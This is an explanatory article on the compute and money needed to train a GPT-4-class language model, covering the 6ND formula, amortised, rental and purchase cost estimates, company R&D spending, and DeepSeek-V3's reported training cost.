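# What it takes to train a GPT-4-class language model, and whether the result can be shared as a file and built on collectively

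## What is a trained language model, and what does "GPT-4-class" mean?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and predicts what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and so do coding assistants. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, became the standard for judging other models. To train such a model, a company runs thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The result is a long list of numbers that a computer can copy like any other file.

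### Weights and tokens

The numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters. The software around them is fairly short and much the same from one model to the next. It converts a text into numbers and combines these with the weights through a stack of layers to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process, so even an answer of several pages is produced one token at a time. Almost all of the difference between a good model and a useless one of the same design is in the weights, so anyone who has the weights and ordinary software to run them has the model.

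The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models that the team, at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, published in November 2026 with an unusually complete account of how it made them. The smallest has about 1.1 billion weights and a vocabulary of 64,256 tokens, and the largest has 379 billion weights and a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. A smaller vocabulary splits the same text into more tokens, so a trillion tokens is somewhat less text for the small model than for the large one.

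### How training sets the weights

The weights start out as random numbers. In pre-training, the longest stage, the software feeds the model passages of text, and the model assigns probabilities to the next token at every position. The software then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Weights that capture rules of grammar or facts of chemistry predict the text better, so training moves the weights toward capturing them, without anyone entering those rules or facts. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific literature, then on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, a step it calls mid-training.

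After pre-training, a model continues documents, so if it is given a question, it may well produce a list of further questions. Post-training teaches it to answer, mainly through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller amount of data, often demonstrations of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the model is updated to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The K2 Team trained five copies of its largest model this way, each on one area such as web search or scientific reasoning. It then merged their weights into a single model, which took a few minutes, and finished with a round of fine-tuning. Post-training took 13.3 days in total.

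GPT-4 is a Transformer, the general design that nearly all current language models share. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the same training sequence. OpenAI pre-trained the model to predict the next token, then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the score comes from people's judgements of answers. The company withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety.

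### Counting the computation

Researchers measure training in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. The usual estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. In the forward pass, the software multiplies the weight by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. It then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error. This takes about twice as many operations because, as *CWM* (2025), a report on a model for writing code, explains, each layer must calculate how the error depends on its weights and how it depends on its inputs. The layer before needs the second result for its own calculation. The backward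 pass therefore takes about 4 operations, which brings the total to 6. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, reaches the same 6 by multiplying 2 by 3.

The smallest K2-Horizon model makes a convenient example. Leaving out the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back, it has 0.881 billion parameters, and it went through 5.03 trillion tokens of pre-training:

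C ≈ 6 × (0.881 × 10^9) × (5.03 × 10^12) ≈ 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second never reaches that speed in training. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, puts the typical speed in large training runs at 30 to 50% of peak. At 40%, one such chip would need about two years to train this model, which is small enough to run on a phone.

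The formula is rough because it leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the ones before it. Attention takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. It typically took less than 10% of the compute in the models that the GPT-3 paper analysed, but models now train on longer passages. *CWM* gives the extra compute per token as 6 × S × d × L, where S is the length of the passage in tokens, d is the width of the attention step and L is the number of layers. At the K2 Team's pre-training length of 8,192 tokens, this adds about 13% for the largest model and about 53% for the smallest. Even an error of 53% is within the factor of three that Epoch AI allows for estimates it labels "confident".

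Post-training compute needs a separate count. Fine-tuning follows the same formula, with D as the number of tokens in the fine-tuning data. Reinforcement learning takes more compute per token because the model must first generate the answers it is trained on. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 10 FLOP per parameter for each token in a common method called GRPO: 2 for the model to generate a group of answers to each prompt, 2 for a reference copy of the model to evaluate them, and the usual 6 for training on them. Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, so its headline figure for a model mostly reflects pre-training.

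### Making a model and running it

Running a finished model takes only the forward pass, which uses about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, according to *Inference economics of language models* (2025). The smallest K2-Horizon model would have to process about 15 trillion tokens, three times its pre-training data, to use as much compute as the formula gives for pre-training.

A developer pays to train a model before anyone can use it, and all the training chips must work on that model at the same time. Running the model costs money for each token it processes, for as long as anyone uses it, and each user's request is independent of the others. Companies can therefore charge by the token. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Someone who downloads a model's weights pays to run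 the model but not to train it.

### Active and total parameters

A dense model uses every weight to process every token. Many large models now use a different design, the mixture of experts, in which layers contain many parallel blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. The largest K2-Horizon model has 192 experts in most of its layers and uses 8 of them at a time. Other parts, including attention, work on every token, so the active share of the whole model is about one sixteenth (23.6 billion of 376 billion parameters, not counting the token tables), higher than the one twenty-fourth of experts used. Developers often put both counts in the name, here 375B-A23B, and *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) gives the practical reason: the total determines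 how much memory a model needs, while the active count affects how much computation it takes to run.

For training compute, N is the number of active parameters, but storage depends on the total number. Leaving idle experts on disk would slow the model down, because there is no way to tell in advance which experts the router will pick for the next token. *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) makes this point about phones and laptops, where memory is scarce.

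The gap between the two counts can be misleading. The table compares the K2-Horizon models with two from *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data that estimates the compute used to train a range of open models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | 6ND, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | 0.88 billion | 0.88 billion | 5.0 trillion | 2.7 × 10^22 |
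| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| K2-Horizon 375B-A23B | 376 billion | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10^24 |

Trinity Large has fifty times as many weights as Qwen3-8B but took less compute to pre-train. Putting the total of 376 billion weights into the formula for the last model would give 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is sixteen times too high and more than the usual estimate for GPT-4.

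### Precision, and what a developer releases

A model's precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. The K2 Team's main release uses 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, so its 379 billion weights fill 758 gigabytes. Quantisation means rewriting the weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits, they take up roughly a quarter of the space, but the model's quality may drop somewhat.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models open source, but the weights alone are enough to run and modify a model but not to reproduce it. Fully open models, which also come with their training data and training code, are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the account of training data asked for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition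 of open source. The same survey mentions a Swiss public consortium that did release weights, data and code for a national model. K2-Horizon is also fully open, with 21.6 terabytes of training data, 17 code repositories and 380 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during training. Part of its later training data, however, comes only as software for regenerating it.

### Two meanings of "like GPT-4"

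GPT-4 became a yardstick partly because it stayed ahead for so long. According to the news site The Decoder, it led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Since then, models have held the top spot for a median of about seven weeks.

A GPT-4-class model is about as capable as the original GPT-4 of March 2023, regardless of the resources used to train it. A model trained with about as much compute as GPT-4, roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, is GPT-4-scale, and people may mean either when they call a model "like GPT-4". The compute figure is uncertain because OpenAI has published neither the parameter count nor the number of training tokens. Epoch AI labels its estimate "speculative", meaning it could be off by a factor of about 30 in either direction.

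The distinction between GPT-4's capability and the compute used to train it hardly mattered in 2023, but it does now. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score per model, on a scale that Epoch AI fixed by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. With data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put the original GPT-4 at 126, with a 90% interval from about 121 to 130. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2026, scored 145, well above GPT-4, but was almost certainly trained with far less compute. Its name indicates 3 billion active parameters. To reach GPT-4-scale in pre-training, a model of that size would have to process about 1,100 trillion tokens, roughly thirty times the 36 trillion that *UberWeb* lists for Alibaba's earlier Qwen3 models.

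Scores of this kind overstate the ability of some models, because developers can tune a model to do well on known tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. Such tuning is unlikely to explain a 19-point lead by itself, but a small model that scores 127 could well be weaker in everyday use than GPT-4 was.

The frontier has moved much further. Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and tests, so scores from different months can't be compared directly. In the version that the website Globaia charted in November 2026, the original GPT-4 scores 122 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 174. That gap is more than two and a half times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Anthropic reports that, in testing before its release, Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in black hole physics and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's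 Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. The model had more trouble with ordinary office work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

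## What did it cost to train GPT-4, and what do the published figures leave out?

Published figures for the cost of GPT-4 range from about $40 million to about $800 million, mostly because they count different things. The lowest covers the electricity used and the value the hardware lost during the final training run, which directly produced the released model. The highest is the price of buying that hardware new. Neither includes the cost of earlier experiments or the pay of the people who ran them.

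### GPT-4's compute, worked out from the hardware

Without GPT-4's parameter and token counts, outsiders can't use the formula 6ND, but they can work from the hardware:

C = number of chips × seconds of training × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that training achieves. Peak speed is the only one of these inputs that is public. Nvidia's A100, the chip that OpenAI reportedly used, can do 312 × 10^12 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. The other figures come from a leaked account of GPT-4's design and training, which SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, published in July 2023. *GPT-4 Tokens*, a web page that reposts the leaked figures, lists about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at a utilisation of about 32 to 36%. It attributes the low utilisation partly to failures that forced OpenAI to restart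 from saved checkpoints.

For a run of 95 days at 34% utilisation, the arithmetic is:

25,000 chips × 95 days × 24 hours = 57 million chip-hours

57 million × 3,600 seconds × (312 × 10^12) × 0.34 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP

The extremes of the leaked ranges give 1.9 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the leaked total of 2.15 × 10^25 falls between them. This agreement is weak evidence, because whoever compiled the leak may have calculated the total in the same way. The leaked price doesn't quite fit the other leaked figures. At about $1 per chip-hour (one chip working, or reserved, for one hour), a cost of $63 million implies 63 million chip-hours, which would have taken 25,000 chips about 105 days. These discrepancies are small, but any errors in the leak, including large ones, also affect every cost figure below.

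### The value that the hardware lost

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed public account of the cost. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Stanford University, studied 41 frontier models, defined as those among the ten with the most training compute when they were released. They estimate costs in three ways and prefer the one that treats the hardware as an asset that loses value.

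A developer that buys chips still has them when the run ends. They are worth less by then, because newer chips do more work per dollar. The amortised cost of a run is the part of the hardware's value used up while it lasted. To calculate it, Cottier and colleagues start with the price of a chip and add its share of the server and the network:

acquisition cost per chip = chip price × chip-to-server factor × server-to-cluster factor

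They then reduce this to what the hardware was worth when training began:

start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ 10^(r × t)

Here t is the number of years between the date the hardware became available and the start of training, and r is the rate of depreciation. They set r at 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, which is how fast the performance per dollar of AI chips had improved. Since 10^0.14 is about 1.38, a dollar buys 38% more computing each year, and a one-year-old chip is worth about 72% of its original price. The last step finds the loss during the run:

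amortised hardware cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × r × ln 10

The middle term converts chip-hours to chip-years, since a year has 8,760 hours. The product r × ln 10, about 0.32, is the yearly rate at which the hardware is losing value when training begins. The formula assumes the hardware keeps losing the same amount of value each day, although the true loss slows a little as the hardware gets cheaper. For a three-month run, this overstates the loss only slightly, at 8.4% of the starting value instead of 8.0%.

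Electricity needs its own formula:

energy cost = electricity price × rated power × average share of rated power drawn × data centre overhead × chip-hours

With the leaked chip-hours, these formulas come out very close to the published $40 million for GPT-4:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware per chip, new | $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Hardware per chip at the start of training | $30,600 ÷ 10^(0.14 × 1.75) | $17,400 |
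| Value lost during the run | $17,400 × (57 million ÷ 8,760) × 0.322 | $36.5 million |
| Electricity | $0.08 × 0.8 kW × 0.75 × 1.1 × 57 million | $3.0 million |
| Total | | $39.5 million |

The $15,000 is the price of an A100 in 2020. Servers holding eight A100s sold for about 1.66 times the price of the chips alone, and the factor 1.23 covers the equipment that connects the servers. The 1.75 years run from August 2020 to May 2022. The start date is three months after the A100's release, to allow for delivery, and the end date is based on GPT-4 finishing training in August 2022. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips draw 75% of their rated power on average and that cooling and power distribution add 10%. The 0.8 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, and the 8 cents per kilowatt-hour are round numbers assumed for this example. Doubling the electricity price would add only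 $3 million.

On these figures, the cluster was worth about $435 million when training began and lost about 8% of that value during the run. The same training run on the same chips a year earlier would have had a higher amortised cost, because the hardware was worth more then.

The choice of depreciation rate has a fairly small effect on the estimates. Faster depreciation makes the hardware lose more of its value during the run but also leaves it worth less at the start, and the two effects partly cancel. When Cottier and colleagues lowered r to 0.10, their estimates fell by 15% on average, and raising it to 0.18 increased them by 10%. The price of the chips and the number of chip-hours are much bigger sources of error, with chip-hours reliable only to within a factor of three. Cottier and colleagues give an overall 90% interval of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate for models trained on chips of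 this kind, which for GPT-4 is $12 million to $160 million.

### Renting the chips

Another way to price the run is to multiply chip-hours by what a cloud company charges:

rental cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

Cottier and colleagues looked up historical prices, using Microsoft's for OpenAI because the two companies are partners. By default, they took the hourly price under a three-year commitment. Cloud companies had quoted them prices well below the public list, and they judged the three-year rate closest to what a large developer would pay, even for a shorter period.

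Rental costs were about twice as high as amortised costs on average. At that ratio, GPT-4's final run would have cost about $80 million at rental prices, or $1.40 per chip-hour, compared with $0.70 on the amortised method. The leaked $1 per chip-hour falls between the two. The shorter summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), explains that rental prices overstate the cost of many frontier models because the developers often own their hardware. Rental prices also have to cover the cloud company's buildings and staff, the hours when nobody rents its chips, and its profit.

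Often there is an estimate of a model's training compute but no record of its chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give the general conversion from FLOP to dollars:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the price per chip-hour. For GPT-4, 2.15 × 10^25 FLOP on A100s at 34% utilisation comes to 56 million chip-hours. The cost estimate is only as accurate as the figures used for utilisation and price, and developers seldom publish either. If utilisation were 17% instead of 34%, the cost would double.

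Two developers have published enough about real runs to test both methods. BLOOM is an open model with 176 billion parameters, made by a large research collaboration. Its final run used 37% of the project's energy, so Cottier and colleagues assign it the same share of a €3 million grant, or about $1.2 million. Their amortised estimate is $0.8 million and their rental estimate is $2.0 million. For OPT-175B, its attempt to replicate GPT-3, Meta logged 793.5 hours at $2,500 per hour, or $1.98 million. The amortised method gives $0.7 million and the rental method $1.5 million.

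In both cases, the developer's cost was higher than the amortised estimate, by a factor of about 1.5 for BLOOM and 2.8 for OPT. Applying the same factors to the $40 million estimate for GPT-4's final run would give $60 million to $110 million. Two much smaller models are weak evidence for that range, but they suggest that $40 million is a low estimate of what a developer pays.

How much OpenAI paid to train GPT-4 depends on its private terms with Microsoft. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft owned the data centres OpenAI used in 2024. If Microsoft also owned the ones used in 2022, it bore the loss of value, and OpenAI paid the rate the two companies had agreed.

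### Buying the chips

At $30,600 each, including servers and networking, 25,000 chips cost $766 million. Cottier and colleagues estimate the purchase at $800 million, about twenty times the amortised cost, and consider their estimate accurate to within a factor of two. The cluster had lost about 43% of its value before the run began, and it kept most of the remaining value through the end of the run.

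A company that owns a cluster and will keep it busy afterwards can reasonably count $40 million as the cost of the run. A newcomer would have to raise about $800 million to buy the hardware before training anything, and it would recover much of that only if it had other work for the chips or could sell them. The $80 million estimate for renting applies the three-year contract rate of $1.40 per chip-hour to a three-month job. A cloud company might give a favoured customer that rate, but is unlikely to offer it to everyone. A customer who signed a three-year contract for 25,000 chips at that rate would owe about $920 million.

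Even the $800 million purchase price leaves out the building, its power supply and cooling, maintenance, and interest on any loan. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers make up only 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre, a far bigger site than GPT-4 needed. Some of the other 40% is presumably networking, which the purchase price does include.

### Experiments and staff

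OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given a higher figure than either the amortised or the rental estimate. TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* reports that when he was asked at an MIT event about speculation that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, he said it had cost more than that. He did not say what he was counting and may well have meant the whole project, so his answer doesn't refute the $40 million estimate.

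Cottier and colleagues' third method estimates the cost of whole projects, including experiments, failed attempts, fine-tuning, evaluation and development staff. They applied it to GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. To estimate a project's total compute, they multiply the compute of the final run by a factor estimated from a handful of cases. The smaller versions of GPT-3 alone add 14% to the compute of its main run, and its developers must have run other experiments too. The BLOOM project used about 63% of its compute on smaller models, so its total was about 2.7 times that of the final run. OPT's developers put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. For Meta as a whole, one estimate put the ratio of experiments to training at one to two.

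Based on this evidence, the paper uses a 90% range of 1.2 to 4 times the final run, with a median of 2.2. With that factor, the amortised hardware cost of developing GPT-4 comes to $90 million. The factor is a judgement based on models from 2020 to 2022, which do not include GPT-4.

The staff estimate is even rougher. Cottier and colleagues counted the people credited on each paper, 284 in GPT-4's case, and guessed how much of their time went into the model. For all the models except Gemini Ultra, they allowed anything from 5% to 80% of full time, with a median of 20%. They estimated pay from public data on salaries at AI companies and Google, with a median of $330,000 a year including company shares. On these assumptions, staff made up 29 to 49% of development costs across the four models, hardware 47 to 64% and energy 2 to 6%. Without the shares, the staff portion falls to 19 to 33%.

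Gemini Ultra has the highest staff share, for reasons that may not apply to other models. Google credited 941 people, many of whom probably did little on the project, and it trained the model on chips of its own design, which cost it less than Nvidia's would have. Equity in a young private company, such as OpenAI was then, is also hard to value, because it can be worth little when an employee receives it and a great deal a few years later.

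If the $90 million of hardware was 47 to 64% of GPT-4's total cost, the whole project cost about $140 million to $190 million. That range fits Altman's answer. The estimate still leaves out the cost of buying training data, the data centre staff and the building.

More recent company accounts allow a partial check on the staff share, and they suggest that computing is the larger expense at small developers too. Epoch AI collected figures from two Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their finances when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent $142 million on computing for research and development (R&D) and $48 million on staff. In the first half of that year, Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D computing and $72 million on staff. Staff therefore accounted for 25% of the combined spending at MiniMax and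 28% at Z.ai. Both shares are just below the range for the four models, even though the staff figures include employees who do no research.

### How much research computing goes into final runs

Denain and Wu used the same disclosures to compare the cost of final training runs with the cost of developers' other research computing. They took MiniMax's and Z.ai's R&D computing costs from the listing documents and estimated the cost of the final runs themselves. They then compared the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

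| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share for final runs | Final runs, in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

Companies pay for training some months before they release a model, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models released in a period starting one quarter later. They took each model's compute from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with the formula above. For most models, they assumed Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

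They did not know the utilisation or the rental price, so they used ranges of 15 to 35% for utilisation in pre-training and fine-tuning, and $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for the price. A run of 10^24 FLOP then costs $1.2 million at 35% utilisation and $1.50 per chip-hour, and $5.6 million at 15% and $3.00. To get error bars, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random (Monte Carlo simulation). Each repetition used the same price and utilisation for all models, because they assumed that both depend mostly on the market and the period. An error in either therefore shifts every model's cost in the same direction and doesn't average out.

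MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three. A large part of it comes from Hailuo 02, a video-generation model whose training could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's final runs take 12.2% of its R&D computing, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu could remove Hailuo's final runs from the calculation but not the research behind them. They also use a total of $141 million for twelve months, while Epoch AI's other table has $142 million for the last nine of those months alone. A higher total would make the share smaller.

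Reinforcement learning adds more doubt because Denain and Wu give two ranges for its utilisation, 5 to 20% in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix. Its utilisation is lower because the model has to generate answers during training. Z.ai's known spending covers fees to outside computing providers but not hardware the company owns, so the true share may be somewhat lower than 12.3%.

OpenAI's share depends on how one reads a single accounting item. The $5 billion comes from financial documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and that journalists then reported, so the figures for the last quarter of that year were still projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training and another $1 billion for research computing, spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes research spending $2 billion in 2024 and brings the total to $5 billion. Over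 four years, research spending would be $4 billion, and the final runs would take about 7% of the new total. If OpenAI spent only $1 billion on research computing, they would take 12%.

The rest pays for experiments at various sizes, for generating synthetic training data, and for models the company never releases. Experiments involve more waiting, debugging and failed jobs than a final run does, so a dollar spent on them yields fewer operations. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending.

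These shares imply that total R&D computing costs 4 to 10 times as much as the final runs, well above the median factor of 2.2 that Cottier and colleagues used for GPT-4. The company totals include basic research and abandoned projects that don't belong to any single model, while the factor of 2.2 is supposed to cover the development of one model. The totals also date from 2024 and 2025, and spending patterns may have changed since 2022. If OpenAI already spent in these proportions in 2022, the $90 million of hardware for GPT-4 would understate what the company spent to develop it.

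It would matter a great deal for competition if followers could skip most of the experiments. A company behind the frontier can read what others publish, pick up rumours and see from a rival's product that something is possible. It can also train on a stronger model's outputs, which is called distillation. Denain and Wu reason that such a company should be able to devote a larger share of its R&D computing to final runs than a leader can. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for distillation. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's might be too without Hailuo. Denain and Wu treat the question as open, and estimates for three companies, with error bars this wide, can't settle it.

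### What a frontier run costs at the end of 2026

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, the cost would rise from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about $1.1 billion at the start of 2027, so they predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by then. Growth of 2.0 times a year would instead lead to about $560 million, and 2.9 times to about $2.3 billion.

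Some in the industry expected to get there sooner. Cottier and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in 2024 that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. Others doubted that the growth could last. Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI told Fortune (2024) that "at some point you will hit the limits". In 2023 he had warned that the hardware cost of one new frontier model could in theory exceed US GDP around the mid-2030s.

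The largest training run from that period with a detailed public estimate is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated the cluster's size partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of each range gives about 185 million chip-hours and a rental cost of about $390 million. If the three inputs vary independently, an 80% range is roughly $200 million to $750 million. At $390 million, GPT-4.5 would account for most of the $480 million that OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024.

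Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives other figures for the same model. It uses $200 million for pre-training as an illustration, while a note to the article puts the cost slightly below that of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at around $500 million. None of these figures reaches $1 billion, and the forecast is based on amortised costs, which are usually about half the rental cost.

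Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the record cost of a training run using Epoch AI's amortised estimates. By July 2026, the record had risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars at 2023 prices. Over 40 months, that is growth of about 2.0 times a year, at the bottom of Cottier and colleagues' interval. Their central rate would have brought the record to about $740 million by that date. With less than a month to go, the public estimates don't support the prediction of a $1 billion run by the start of 2027.

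One reason is that OpenAI changed course. GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks. According to Epoch AI, developers had typically used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Then, from around September 2024, new post-training methods for reasoning models let them match a model's performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI had strong rivals and little time, so it focused on improving a smaller model. Although GPT-5 took less compute to train, OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

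Another reason is a shortage of chips. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. A pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP, about 50 times GPT-4's, would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably more, for months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve users and run experiments. Josh You did not expect any developer to carry out a run of that size until 2027. At Denain and Wu's prices and utilisation, $1 billion of rented H800 chips provides between about 2 × 10^26 and 8 × 10^26 FLOP, so a run of 10^27 FLOP on those chips would cost more than $1 billion. Newer chips could lower the cost.

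A developer may nevertheless have spent $1 billion on a run without outsiders knowing. Poleg's chart covers only models with a published estimate, and leading developers' total spending has grown much faster than the record cost of a single run. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports this expense for the first half of 2026, citing documents for the company's planned stock market listing. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. It spent $433 million in all of 2023.

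These sums include the cost of running Claude for customers, so they don't show the cost of training a model. For 2025, Epoch AI put Anthropic's R&D computing at $4.1 billion and its computing for customers at $2.7 billion, so R&D was about 60% of the combined total. If that share still held at the recent rate of $40 billion a year, and if Anthropic spent about a tenth of its R&D computing on final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, it would be spending about $2.4 billion a year on all its final runs, and one of them could cost $1 billion. But this estimate applies OpenAI's spending breakdown from two years earlier to Anthropic, and rapid growth in customers may well have lowered the share for research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how leading developers allocate their compute. A separate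 figure for final runs would make this estimate unnecessary.

Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could carry out 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's final run every month, or about 70 in the time OpenAI needed for one.

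## What does it cost to train a model as good as GPT-4 now?

Renting the chips to train a model at least as good as GPT-4 now costs a few million dollars, compared with about $80 million for GPT-4. DeepSeek-V3's training run made this widely known in late 2024. Both figures cover only the final training run, and a new developer would have to spend much more to reach that stage.

### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

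DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released V3 in December 2024 as an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the time each stage took on Nvidia H800 chips and prices it at $2 per chip-hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
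| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chip-hours come from DeepSeek's own run, but the $2 per chip-hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on its own cluster of 2,048 H800s in a little under two months. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assume, the same chip-hours would cost $4.2 million to $8.4 million. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are both stronger than the original GPT-4.

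DeepSeek stated that the figure excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one part of a model to see how much that part contributes.

People dispute both what the $5.6 million means and whether the chip-hour count is accurate. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says many claims about the low cost of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, are overstated. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people have doubted the chip-hour count.

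The chip-hours look plausible. The formula 6ND gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, so each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, or 35% of its 16-bit peak, which is an ordinary rate. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied its own formulas to the model and got about 2.5 million chip-hours. Both checks assume that DeepSeek's token count is correct. Outsiders can't verify that count as they can the number of weights in the published files, and training on twice as many tokens would have doubled the cost.

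Other developers' runs also make V3's hours believable. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours, 11 times V3's total, on H100s, which have the same peak speed as H800s. Llama is a dense model, so all of its 405 billion parameters are active, which is also 11 times as many as in V3. Since Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, the number of active parameters explains nearly all of the difference in hours. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 6 million H200 hours for Apertus-70B, a dense model from the Swiss consortium, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By 6ND, that is 0.95 million chip-hours per 10^24 FLOP, compared with 0.81 million for V3.

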